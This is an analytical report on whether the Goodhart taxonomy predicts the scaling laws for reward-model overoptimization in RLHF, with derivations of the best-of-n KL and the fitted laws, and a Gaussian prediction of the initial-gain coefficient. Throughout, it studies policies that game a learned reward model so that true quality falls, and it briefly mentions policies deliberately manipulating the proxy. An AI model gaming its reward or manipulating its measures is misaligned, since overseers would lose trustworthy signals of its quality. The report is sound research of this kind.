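# Did the Goodhart taxonomy yield quantitative predictions about reward overoptimization?

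## What are the four Goodhart categories, and how is overoptimization measured?

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. A school that pays its teachers by test scores, for example, may get higher scores without better education. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, quotes both because this training is a very clear case of the problem. Developers train a language model to earn a high score from a second model that imitates human judgment. If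 they train it far enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

In 2017 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a proxy can fail into four informal categories. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, 2022) measured one such failure carefully enough to fit equations to it, then discussed the equations in terms of the four categories. Could anyone have used the categories to predict anything about those equations, or are the categories only names for what the equations describe?

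### The four categories

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from the claim that Goodhart's law covers more than one phenomenon. Garrabrant calls the true goal V and the proxy U. The proxy is something that correlated with V when people observed the two together, and that someone now optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a short announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, repeats the definitions of the four categories with a basketball example for each.

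**Regressional Goodhart.** Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The model is U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal, and X is noise. A point with a large U probably has both a large V and a large X, so V will be predictably smaller than U. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time of the post was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever U and V are not exactly the same. If nothing else is going wrong, the option with the highest U is still the best choice.

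**Extremal Goodhart.** A correlation between U and V observed in ordinary worlds can fail when U is extreme, because those worlds can be very different from the ordinary ones. The model here is looser. It assumes that patterns tend to break at boundaries that are simple to describe, such as "U is very large." Ordinary data contain few such worlds, so V could be small in all of them and the overall correlation would still look strong. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant distinguishes this from the regressional effect using two correlated quantities in a multivariate normal distribution (the multi-dimensional bell curve), which show the regressional effect but not the extremal one. Cutting the distribution off at a boundary brings the extremal effect back.

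**Causal Goodhart.** U correlates with V but does not cause it. V may cause U, or a third factor may cause both. Raising U by a route that bypasses V therefore does not change V. In the example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height correlates with basketball skill and takes up basketball. (Height is now the goal, and skill is the proxy.) Causal Goodhart differs from the other categories in that the problem disappears if one samples worlds with a high U instead of intervening to raise U.

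**Adversarial Goodhart.** Optimizing a proxy U gives other agents a reason to tie their own goals to it. Suppose an agent A has a different goal W, which is naturally opposed to the true goal V because A and the optimizer depend on the same resources. If A knows that someone is optimizing U, A gains by making large values of U coincide with large values of W, which stops them from coinciding with large values of V. For example, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height.

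Only the regressional model is an equation, and anyone can compute with it given distributions for V and X. The other three each describe a condition (a region where things change, a causal path that bypasses the goal, an agent with a motive) and what follows if it holds. The post gives no threshold for how large U must be to count as extreme.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, turned the post into a short paper with more formal models and more subdivisions, but still no data. In their models, a "regulator" with a goal G permits only states where a metric M is at least some threshold c, so raising c means optimizing harder. They split the extremal category in two. Under "model insufficiency", a learned approximation is good only in the observed range, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms start to matter further out. Under "change in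 regime", the relation between metric and goal changes past some point, as wind behaves differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere. They split the causal category by whether the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of goal and metric, on a link between them, or directly on the metric, like a teacher who alters the grades. The adversarial category covers agents who choose what to select for after seeing the regulator's metric, and also "cobra effects", named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them.

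The paper's most important addition for experiments is a statement of what each category needs in order to occur. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, while a causal effect needs an intervention and an adversarial effect needs a second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant also warn that the forms "often occur together". On their account, an adversary may do damage by worsening the regressional noise or by steering the selection into an extreme region. So if an experimenter optimizes a proxy and sees the goal decline, the decline alone doesn't show which category is responsible. To attribute it to a category, the experimenter also has to change a single source of failure while leaving the others alone.

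### Reward models, and two ways to optimize against them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a language model to give helpful answers when nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model. This is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would tend to prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher. The reward model's score is the proxy, U in Garrabrant's notation, and whatever the people wanted from the answers is V.

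The last step uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), slightly changes the policy's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats over many rounds.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that doesn't train the policy. It draws n answers to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. This can still work well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post that explains the mathematics of the method, mentions that best-of-64 did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a system that answered questions using a web browser.

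To plot the damage against the amount of optimization, one needs a unit for the latter. Both n and the number of training steps belong to one method only. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the distribution of answers after optimization, Q is the distribution from the initial policy, and the sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P favours answers that Q would rarely have produced. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Keeping only a subset of answers that has probability p under the initial policy gives a KL of −log p, so keeping the top one per cent gives log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

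Best-of-n does something like keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, which suggests a KL of log n. The expression in general use is slightly smaller:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the correction, we rank all possible answers by proxy score and give each a position u between 0 and 1. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform, while for the highest of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this second density, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

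| n | KL in nats | √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

In the table, which I calculated from the formula, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows slowly with n. Going from a thousand samples to sixty thousand adds about four nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL, not its exact value as many papers had assumed. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which assumes that the policy practically never produces the same answer twice. Their counterexample is a model that only flips a fair coin. Its true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. For long free-form answers and moderate n, the error should be negligible. It might not be for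 a short factual question at n = 60,000, since a policy that gives the top-scoring answer more often than once in 60,000 draws will start to repeat it.

### The 2022 experiment

Measuring how far a proxy leads away from the true goal requires access to that goal, which is normally missing. Human judgments could stand in for it, but fitting a scaling law (an equation for how a result changes with size or effort) takes a great many of them. Gao and colleagues used a model instead of humans. They took the reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, whose count is the usual measure of its size) from InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They treated the reward model's score, called the gold reward, as the truth.

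A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, generated pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held out 10% to validate the reward models and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. Two even smaller proxies did barely better than chance and were dropped. The researchers then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold reward along the way. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. Side experiments varied the amount of comparison data and tried a 6-billion-parameter policy.

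In one example from the paper, the prompt is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy is a small model with 12 million parameters. At n = 10, the winning answer is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the winner is a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner is a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, but averaging over many prompts produces smooth curves. The proxy reward keeps climbing, while the gold reward climbs for a while, levels off, and then falls. Optimizing past the gold reward's peak is overoptimization.

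Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert points out. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at what the reward model scores, even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted.

In the synthetic design, the gold model stands in for a person, so the experiment can't measure the gap between human labels and human intentions (for example, when people choose an answer that merely looks right). Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation. They also mention that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to real people. But the design is cheap and repeatable, and others have adopted it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits Gao and colleagues with introducing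 it.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward against d = √KL, the optimization distance. The square root is there because KL behaves like a squared distance. Slide a bell curve of unit variance sideways by δ, for instance, and the KL between the old curve and the new one is δ²/2. In terms of d, the average gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

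Both forms are empirical; the researchers chose them by testing candidates against their curves. In each, α governs the initial gain and β the later decline, and both coefficients may depend on the reward model's size and training data. The researchers acknowledge that the reinforcement learning law cannot be right for very small d, because its slope grows without bound as d approaches zero.

For best-of-n the curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

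d = α/2β,

and putting this back into the law gives a peak height of

α²/2β − α²/4β = α²/4β.

(The caption of the paper's chart of predicted maximum scores prints α/2β. That is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak therefore lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the bracket α − β log d reduces to β, so the height is simply βd.

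The figures in this paragraph are this report's own arithmetic. Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning law, it does so at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, with a height of 1 and an n of roughly 150, and losing the whole gain takes about 24 million samples. With the same values, the reinforcement learning law peaks at d ≈ 20, so coefficients from the two laws are not comparable. The reinforcement learning peak is also sensitive to the ratio α/β, since raising it by 1 always multiplies the peak distance by e.

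The meaning of d also differs between the two laws. At equal KL, reinforcement learning has achieved less improvement than best-of-n and also done less damage. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward can increase KL without changing either score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure within one method of optimization but should not be used to compare two methods.

### How much can a category predict?

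"Predicts" can mean many things, and most disagreement about the taxonomy would come from people using the word in different senses if we didn't grade them. A five-step scale, ordered by how much a claim rules out, is enough.

| Step | What the claim commits someone to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A label only | Nothing about the outcome | Calling a drop in gold reward "extremal" after seeing it |
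| 2. A direction | The sign of a difference or a change | The gold reward will come out below the proxy reward |
| 3. A shape or a comparison between conditions | The course of a curve, or which of two set-ups does better | The gold reward rises and then falls; a larger reward model delays the fall |
| 4. A functional form | An equation with free coefficients | R = d(α − βd), with α and β left to fit |
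| 5. A parameter value | A number | A stated β for a reward model of a given size |

The scale does not account for timing. An equation sits at step four whether someone wrote it down before collecting the data that test it, which makes it an advance prediction, or found it by fitting a finished curve, which accommodates the data.

In the regressional category, the equation U = V + X alone predicts little more than the direction of an effect, and even that depends on what X may be. Adding the assumptions that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with known variances, makes numerical predictions possible. Much of the content of those predictions comes from the assumptions about the distributions, which are not part of the 2017 definition and may or may not hold for a reward model.

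## Did the taxonomy shape the 2022 scaling-law study, or was it applied to finished results?

A taxonomy can guide research without predicting numbers, for instance by suggesting which experiments to run. There is little sign that Garrabrant's taxonomy guided the 2022 study even in this way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found their two equations by trying out candidates, then used the taxonomy to interpret the coefficients. But there is a serious argument that the taxonomy did shape the study, and researchers don't always present their ideas in the order they had them.

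### The case for guidance

Gao and colleagues devote section 4.2 of the 2022 paper to the taxonomy and relate each of its four categories to their experiment. They interpret α as a sign of regressional Goodhart and β mostly as a sign of extremal Goodhart. They list adversarial Goodhart among the topics for future experiments because it might cause sudden changes that break the trends they measured. They end the discussion with the hope that others will continue "further bridging conceptual and empirical alignment research."

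Gao also posted a summary of the results on LessWrong, where Garrabrant had published the taxonomy five years earlier. The post advertises jobs to readers interested in the intersection of alignment theory and experiment, and it lists Goodhart's law first among the topics the group wanted to study using large language models. So at least one of the three researchers knew this literature and wanted to connect experiments to it.

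One can also defend the taxonomy as a diagnostic tool, which wouldn't need an equation for the gold reward. A doctor's list of the causes of fever doesn't predict anyone's temperature, but it helps the doctor decide what to check and how to treat it. The four categories could likewise help identify why a proxy is failing and what to do about it. If the proxy is noisy, a less noisy one helps. If optimization has left the range where the proxy was accurate, it helps to stay closer to that range or to collect data further out. If someone is gaming the measure, more data of the same kind may not help.

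The 2022 paper has one example of this modest use. The researchers infer that retraining the reward model between rounds should reduce the extremal part of the damage but not the regressional part. The categories help describe what the remedy would fix. However, leogao attributes the prediction to the functional form and a few extra assumptions, so the categories only provide names for the two terms.

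The choice of experiments also suggests that the taxonomy did not raise the study's questions. Gao and colleagues varied reward model size, the amount of comparison data, policy size, the optimization method, and the strength of a KL penalty. None of these isolates a Goodhart category. Their stated expectations come from ordinary machine learning. For example, they hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss (the error on held-out comparisons) would stand up to optimization equally well, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this. When reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, the researchers checked whether the cause was too few training steps. Going through the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, while four times as much fresh data helped substantially. They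 also thought that a larger policy might overoptimize sooner, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policy sizes.

The comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning comes closest to an experiment that the taxonomy could have suggested, since Garrabrant had distinguished sampling high-scoring cases from intervening to raise the score. But the researchers give a different reason for the comparison, which is that similarities between the methods might point to something fundamental about overoptimization and differences might suggest better algorithms. The taxonomy did provide a question about adversarial Goodhart for future work, but there is no good evidence that it prompted the questions the researchers answered.

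### Where the equations came from

Gao and colleagues are explicit about the origin of both laws. They chose them "through experimentation", using all their curves for different reward model sizes and amounts of data. In an appendix they describe the alternatives that they rejected for reinforcement learning. Ideally, they write, the curve would have a finite slope at d = 0. Two candidates had this property:

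R = d(α − β log(1 + d)) and

R = d(α − βd^γ).

The first was substantially worse at extrapolating. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number was possible, but it added a third coefficient. The second candidate also has a third coefficient, γ, and the best fits made γ small. When γ is small, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, which gives

d(α − βd^γ) ≈ d((α − β) − βγ log d).

This is the reinforcement learning law with α − β in place of α and βγ in place of β. The extra coefficient therefore added little beyond a sensible slope at zero, and the researchers kept the simpler form.

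The 2022 study compared forms by how well they fitted, how well they extrapolated and how many coefficients they needed. With γ = 1, the second candidate is exactly the best-of-n law, and as γ shrinks towards zero it approaches the reinforcement learning law. Within this family, the two methods differ only in the exponent γ, and the taxonomy's four definitions give no information about its value.

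The researchers were less successful at fitting the proxy reward. For best-of-n, the proxy scores look almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and the researchers found no satisfactory replacement. This also hints that they weren't working from a theory. A model like U = V + X ties the proxy and the goal together, so one would expect it to produce both curves or neither, whereas trial and error can easily find one and miss the other.

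The forum summary is also consistent with the taxonomy having been applied to finished results. In it, leogao describes "some initial correspondences" between the terms of the equations and the taxonomy, and adds that the researchers suspect there may be deeper theoretical reasons for the equations' forms. If they had derived the equations from the taxonomy, they would already have had a theoretical reason for those forms.

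Gao and colleagues published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023. They kept the heading "Relation to Goodhart Taxonomy" and the names of all four categories, but cut the paragraphs on the extremal, causal and adversarial ones, leaving only the discussion of regressional Goodhart, which comes with a formula. They also cut the sentence about bridging conceptual and empirical work, and changed "less goodharting" in the results to "less overoptimization." Adversarial Goodhart remains on the list of future work. Readers of this version learn that well-behaved noise alone cannot explain the fall in gold reward, but not that the researchers mainly blamed extremal Goodhart for it.

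The equations and experiments remained after these cuts, so they evidently didn't depend on the removed paragraphs. Conference papers have length limits, and interpretation is one of the easier things to cut, so its removal isn't evidence that the researchers changed their minds.

### The test at 60,000 samples

The study contains one strict advance prediction. Gao and colleagues settled on R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and compared the results with curves fitted to the earlier data. They call this "a true advance prediction" and report that the predictions were accurate.

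Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 increases d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. A calculation made for this report, with made-up coefficients, suggests that this is enough to tell a good equation from a bad one. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n law gives a gold reward of 0.75 at d = 1, 0.95 at d = 2.43 and 0.66 at d = 3.16. A logarithmic law that agrees with it at the first two points gives 0.91 at the third. Between the first two points the curves never differ by more than 0.07, which noise could hide, but at n = 60,000 they differ by about 0.24.

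Making the prediction required the equation, its fitted coefficients and the formula that converts n to KL. Removing the taxonomy from the paper would not change any predicted value.

The taxonomy could not have predicted the fitted law on its own. With suitable assumptions about the noise, the regressional category implies that the gold reward keeps rising as the proxy reward rises. The extremal category implies that the proxy will stop tracking the goal at some point, but not where this happens or how fast the gold reward then changes. It would also have fit if the gold reward had levelled off before 10 nats or dropped sharply. On the five-step scale, the fitted law reaches the last step because it gives a number for each n, while the extremal category gives only a direction or, generously, a rough shape.

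The reinforcement learning law passed a weaker test. Gao and colleagues fitted its coefficients to the lower part of each curve and checked the extrapolation against the rest, but they had already seen all the data when they chose the form. They added a sentence clarifying this to the chart's caption in the 2023 version. They also chose the law partly because it extrapolated better than the version with log(1 + d), so its success at extrapolating is less impressive than it looks.

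### Do the effects separate?

In the comments under the forum summary, a reader doubted the interpretation of the coefficients and didn't see why the different Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. leogao replied that some subset of regressional Goodhart can be "cleanly separated out", but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry." In that subset, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, the gold reward is normally distributed, and the noise is either normal or confined to a very small range. A proof in the paper's appendix assumes these conditions.

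The reader wanted to think up an example to explain the objection. Basic calculus provides one. Near zero, any smooth curve that starts at the origin is approximately

R(d) ≈ R′(0)d + ½R″(0)d².

To second order, a curve that rises at first and bends downwards follows the best-of-n law, with α = R′(0) and β = −½R″(0). A single cause can produce such a curve, and with it both coefficients, so a good two-term fit does not show that two kinds of failure are at work. Evidence for two kinds would have to come from an experiment that changes only one factor, for example the noise in the proxy, and finds that α changes while β does not.

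The 2022 paper's examples of extremal and causal Goodhart would be hard to tell apart in practice. For extremal Goodhart, Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where this is true. For causal Goodhart, they imagine one that rewards length because informative answers tend to be long. In both cases, answers would get longer while their quality stalled. The right label depends on why length and quality went together in the training data, which the gold reward curve doesn't show.

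Gao also broke the problem down differently in the same discussion. In answer to another comment, leogao listed three gaps in RLHF:

- between the reward model's training conditions and the new answers it has to judge;
- between the reward model and the comparison data, which it captures imperfectly;
- between the data and what people actually intended.

The first gap resembles extremal Goodhart, but Gao didn't draw the connection. The list of gaps follows the stages of the training process, which makes it easier to use in an experiment. For example, the gold-model design removes the third gap by construction.

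Someone else asked whether ten reward models of 10 million parameters would do better together than one with 100 million. The regressional category offers at least a starting point: if the ten models' errors were independent noise, averaging them would cut its variance to a tenth. Gao guessed that a naive ensemble would do a lot worse, because ensembling "doesn't seem to work very well." A quick forum reply is weak evidence, but the question called for a prediction, and Gao based his on practical experience.

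### What would the study have looked like without the taxonomy?

Most of the study's components came from earlier work on training language models. Gao and colleagues took the KL formula for best-of-n from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper on summarization. They treated KL as a squared distance, following Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. They also cite that paper for the roughly straight proxy curves and for the practice of collecting fresh comparisons during training. The WebGPT paper provided an efficient method for estimating the scores at many values of n at once, and InstructGPT provided the general set-up and the gold model.

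The closest precursor to the paper is OpenAI's post on measuring Goodhart's law, published six months earlier, in April 2022. OpenAI assumes the true objective is available, measures optimization by KL divergence, and shows how to track the true objective as n grows in best-of-n sampling. The post's main text refers to Goodhart's law throughout but never mentions the taxonomy's four categories.

The post may also explain the choice of n = 60,000. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far. The later paper does not attribute the number to the post, but the match suggests that it was chosen to push best-of-n to the point where the true objective usually began to fall under reinforcement learning.

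It is therefore easy to imagine the same study without the taxonomy, with the same experiments, the same two laws and the same test. The 2023 version is already close to this. The main thing missing would be the 2022 warning from Gao and colleagues that the laws may break down once policies can manipulate the proxy on purpose, which matters to anyone who wants to extrapolate. The taxonomy gave them a name for this danger, but their argument for taking it seriously comes from a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Hubinger, Garrabrant and colleagues, which they cite for the claim that systems might become this capable.

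The study is much harder to imagine without Goodhart's law itself, which the researchers invoke in the abstract and in the first sentence of the introduction. Conceptual work did shape the project in this broad sense. But the law is decades older than the taxonomy, and Garrabrant added the division into four types.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton don't describe how the project began in either the paper or the forum summary. They give a practical motive, which is that developers need to know how far they can safely optimize against a learned model. Schulman's interview on the podcast TalkRL, though largely about WebGPT, gives some idea of how he thought about the problem. He explains that after some reinforcement learning, the policy has exploited flaws or noise in the reward model, which may also be inaccurate for the new distribution of answers. The remedy is to collect new comparisons and refit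 the reward model. He worries less about noise than about consistent human biases, such as a preference for long answers.

This describes much of what the regressional and extremal categories cover, without using their names. The taxonomy may still have influenced him, but it is less necessary as an explanation, since someone who trains these models will run into both problems anyway.

### Does it matter which came first?

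Even if the researchers did bring in the categories last, philosophers of science disagree about whether such timing matters. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Barnes, 2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the dispute. Predictivism holds that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell defended this view on the grounds that a theory can't predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later suggested that predictivism seems right because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. In his view, the hypothesis gets its extra credibility from that reason and none from the timing.

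Patrick Maher's thought experiment is probably the best intuitive case for prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds a guess that the hundredth will be heads. Another person announces all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, which fits the same 99 tosses, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. Maher argues that this is because the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method.

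Colin Howson's counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, uses an urn with an unknown mix of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and then proposes that the fraction of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The hypothesis comes from the data, yet the data support it strongly, because a trustworthy model of the draws leaves only the fraction of black tickets to estimate.

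Hitchcock and Sober suggest a way to reconcile such cases in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They propose that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of one data set. The scaling laws carried this risk, because anyone who tries several equations on a finished set of curves may end up with one that happens to suit those curves. The run to n = 60,000 was a good safeguard for best-of-n. The researchers had weaker safeguards for reinforcement learning, where they used an equation with only two coefficients and checked it on data they had already seen.

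The difference is also why it matters that they labeled the two tests correctly. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, describes a scientist who presents an accommodation as a prediction. She seems to be claiming more support than she has, which makes sense only if predictions tend to carry more weight.

Garrabrant published the four definitions in 2017, so he couldn't have adjusted them to fit curves from 2022. Some philosophers think dates are irrelevant to whether evidence supports a theory, a position that *Prediction and accommodation revisited* defends. Another standard is whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory. Astronomers knew about Mercury's peculiar orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, but on the usual account he didn't use it to construct the theory, so explaining the orbit still counts as a success. The 2022 curves are new evidence for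 the taxonomy by both standards, but the definitions imply so little about the curves that there is hardly anything for the evidence to support.

However, Gao and colleagues paired α with regressional Goodhart and β with extremal Goodhart when they already had the equations, so the pairing's fit with the equations is little evidence for it. Karl Popper objected to theories so flexible that their defenders could explain any outcome, and the pairing has some of this flexibility. A large β would mean a lot of extremal Goodhart and a small β only a little, so no value of β could count against the pairing. To gain support, the pairing needs either a consequence that could turn out to be false or, as with Howson's urn, a trustworthy model that leaves only a number to estimate.

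## Does the regressional category predict a number?

If the goal V and the noise X are both normally distributed, the regressional equation U = V + X gives a value for α, the coefficient that determines the initial gain in the 2022 scaling laws. One can calculate this value before any optimization. If they are not normally distributed, the same equation allows almost any outcome.

### The Gaussian identity

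Gao and colleagues prove the central result in an appendix to their 2022 paper. It gives the average gold reward of the answers whose proxy score is u. The result assumes that the gold reward V of the answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and that the proxy adds independent normal noise X with mean zero and variance τ².

To find out, split V into a multiple of the proxy and a remainder, V = kU + W, and choose k so that W is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is σ², since the noise adds nothing to it, and the variance of U is σ² + τ². So k has to be σ²/(σ² + τ²). For jointly normal quantities, uncorrelated also means independent, so W averages zero at every proxy score. This leaves

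E[V | U = u] = u · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

If the noise and the gold reward have equal variances, for example, the fraction is one half. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, so the shortfall grows with the score.

Under these assumptions, as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the selected sample's average proxy score rises, and its average gold reward rises by a fixed positive fraction of that increase. The average gold reward therefore cannot decline. Gao and colleagues observed a decline, so they conclude that either the noise violates the assumptions or some other kind of Goodhart effect is present.

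They also prove an approximate version for noise of any shape that stays within a very small range. The expected gold reward of an answer that scores u is then about u + τ²·f′(u)/f(u), where f is the density of the gold reward. Above the average, answers get rarer as the gold reward rises, so f′ is negative and the expected gold reward falls short of u. More answers have a gold reward just below u than just above it, so an answer that scores u is more likely to have had an error that raised its score than one that lowered it.

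Gao and colleagues use the identity to interpret α, the initial slope of the gold reward plotted against the optimization distance d. Proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

### A number for α

The identity can also give α itself, a step that the 2022 paper doesn't take. The calculations in this subsection are this report's own.

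Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward among answers to the same prompt. In the model above, ρ² equals σ²/(σ² + τ²), the fraction in the identity. Let m be the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The proxy's standard deviation is σ/ρ, so the winner of best-of-n has an expected proxy score of mσ/ρ. Multiplying by ρ² gives its expected gold reward:

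E[V of the winner] = ρσm.

The scaling law uses d instead of m, but for best-of-n the two are almost proportional.

| n | m | d | m/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | about 4.27 | 3.16 | 1.35 |

The expected gold reward is therefore about 1.3ρσd, so in the best-of-n law, R = d(α − βd), α is about 1.3ρσ and β is close to zero. Because the ratio m/d rises slowly, the best-fitting β would be slightly negative, around −0.02ρσ. The gold slope divided by the proxy slope should be ρ².

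One could estimate ρ and σ by sampling several answers per prompt from the initial policy and scoring them with both the reward model and the gold model. ρ and σ must be calculated within each prompt, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model that only detects which prompts are easy might correlate well with the gold model overall but not help choose between answers.

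Ordinary validation accuracy would also do. If proxy and gold reward are jointly normal, they agree on the better of two random answers with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. The synthetic labels in the 2022 experiment always follow the gold scores, so this probability is just the proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons. With σ = 1, the predictions are:

| Held-out accuracy | ρ | Predicted α | Predicted gold reward at n = 1,000 |
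|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.05 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.24 | 3.08 |

Under the Gaussian assumptions, the regressional category therefore reaches the top step of the five-step scale, because it predicts a parameter value with nothing left to fit. Gao and colleagues plot α for each reward model size but don't report within-prompt correlations, so their charts alone aren't enough to test this prediction.

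They do contradict the prediction for β, because β is large enough to make the gold reward fall. The proxy scores also show a smaller discrepancy. If they were normally distributed, their curve against d would bend very slightly upwards, like m/d in the table. Gao and colleagues found that it bends slightly downwards. Either the proxy scores have a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution, or the usual KL formula, which is only an upper bound, overstates the distance at large n.

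The prediction is less accurate for reinforcement learning. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score. When the scores are normally distributed, this shifts their mean without changing their spread, and the expected gold reward is exactly √2·ρσd, or about 1.41ρσd. Reinforcement learning should therefore do slightly better than best-of-n at the same KL. In the 2022 experiment it did far worse, because PPO used much more KL for the same gain. The formula is an upper bound for reinforcement learning, since no policy can raise a normally distributed proxy score further for the same KL.

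If α is regressional, it should also increase with ρ. Larger reward models led to better gold scores in the experiment, which suggests that they were more accurate, so their α should be larger. Yet Gao and colleagues found that they could hold α constant across all reward model sizes for reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence against reading that α as regressional, because α in the reinforcement learning law is the gold reward at d = 1, not an initial slope, and whatever causes the later decline may already have had some influence by d = 1.

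### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts did this kind of arithmetic long before anyone applied it to reward models. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

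The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85 (m for n = 3), so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. In the notation above, the expected disappointment is mτ²/√(σ² + τ²), with σ = 0 and τ = 1 here. If the true values also varied, with a standard deviation of one, the expected disappointment would fall to 0.60.

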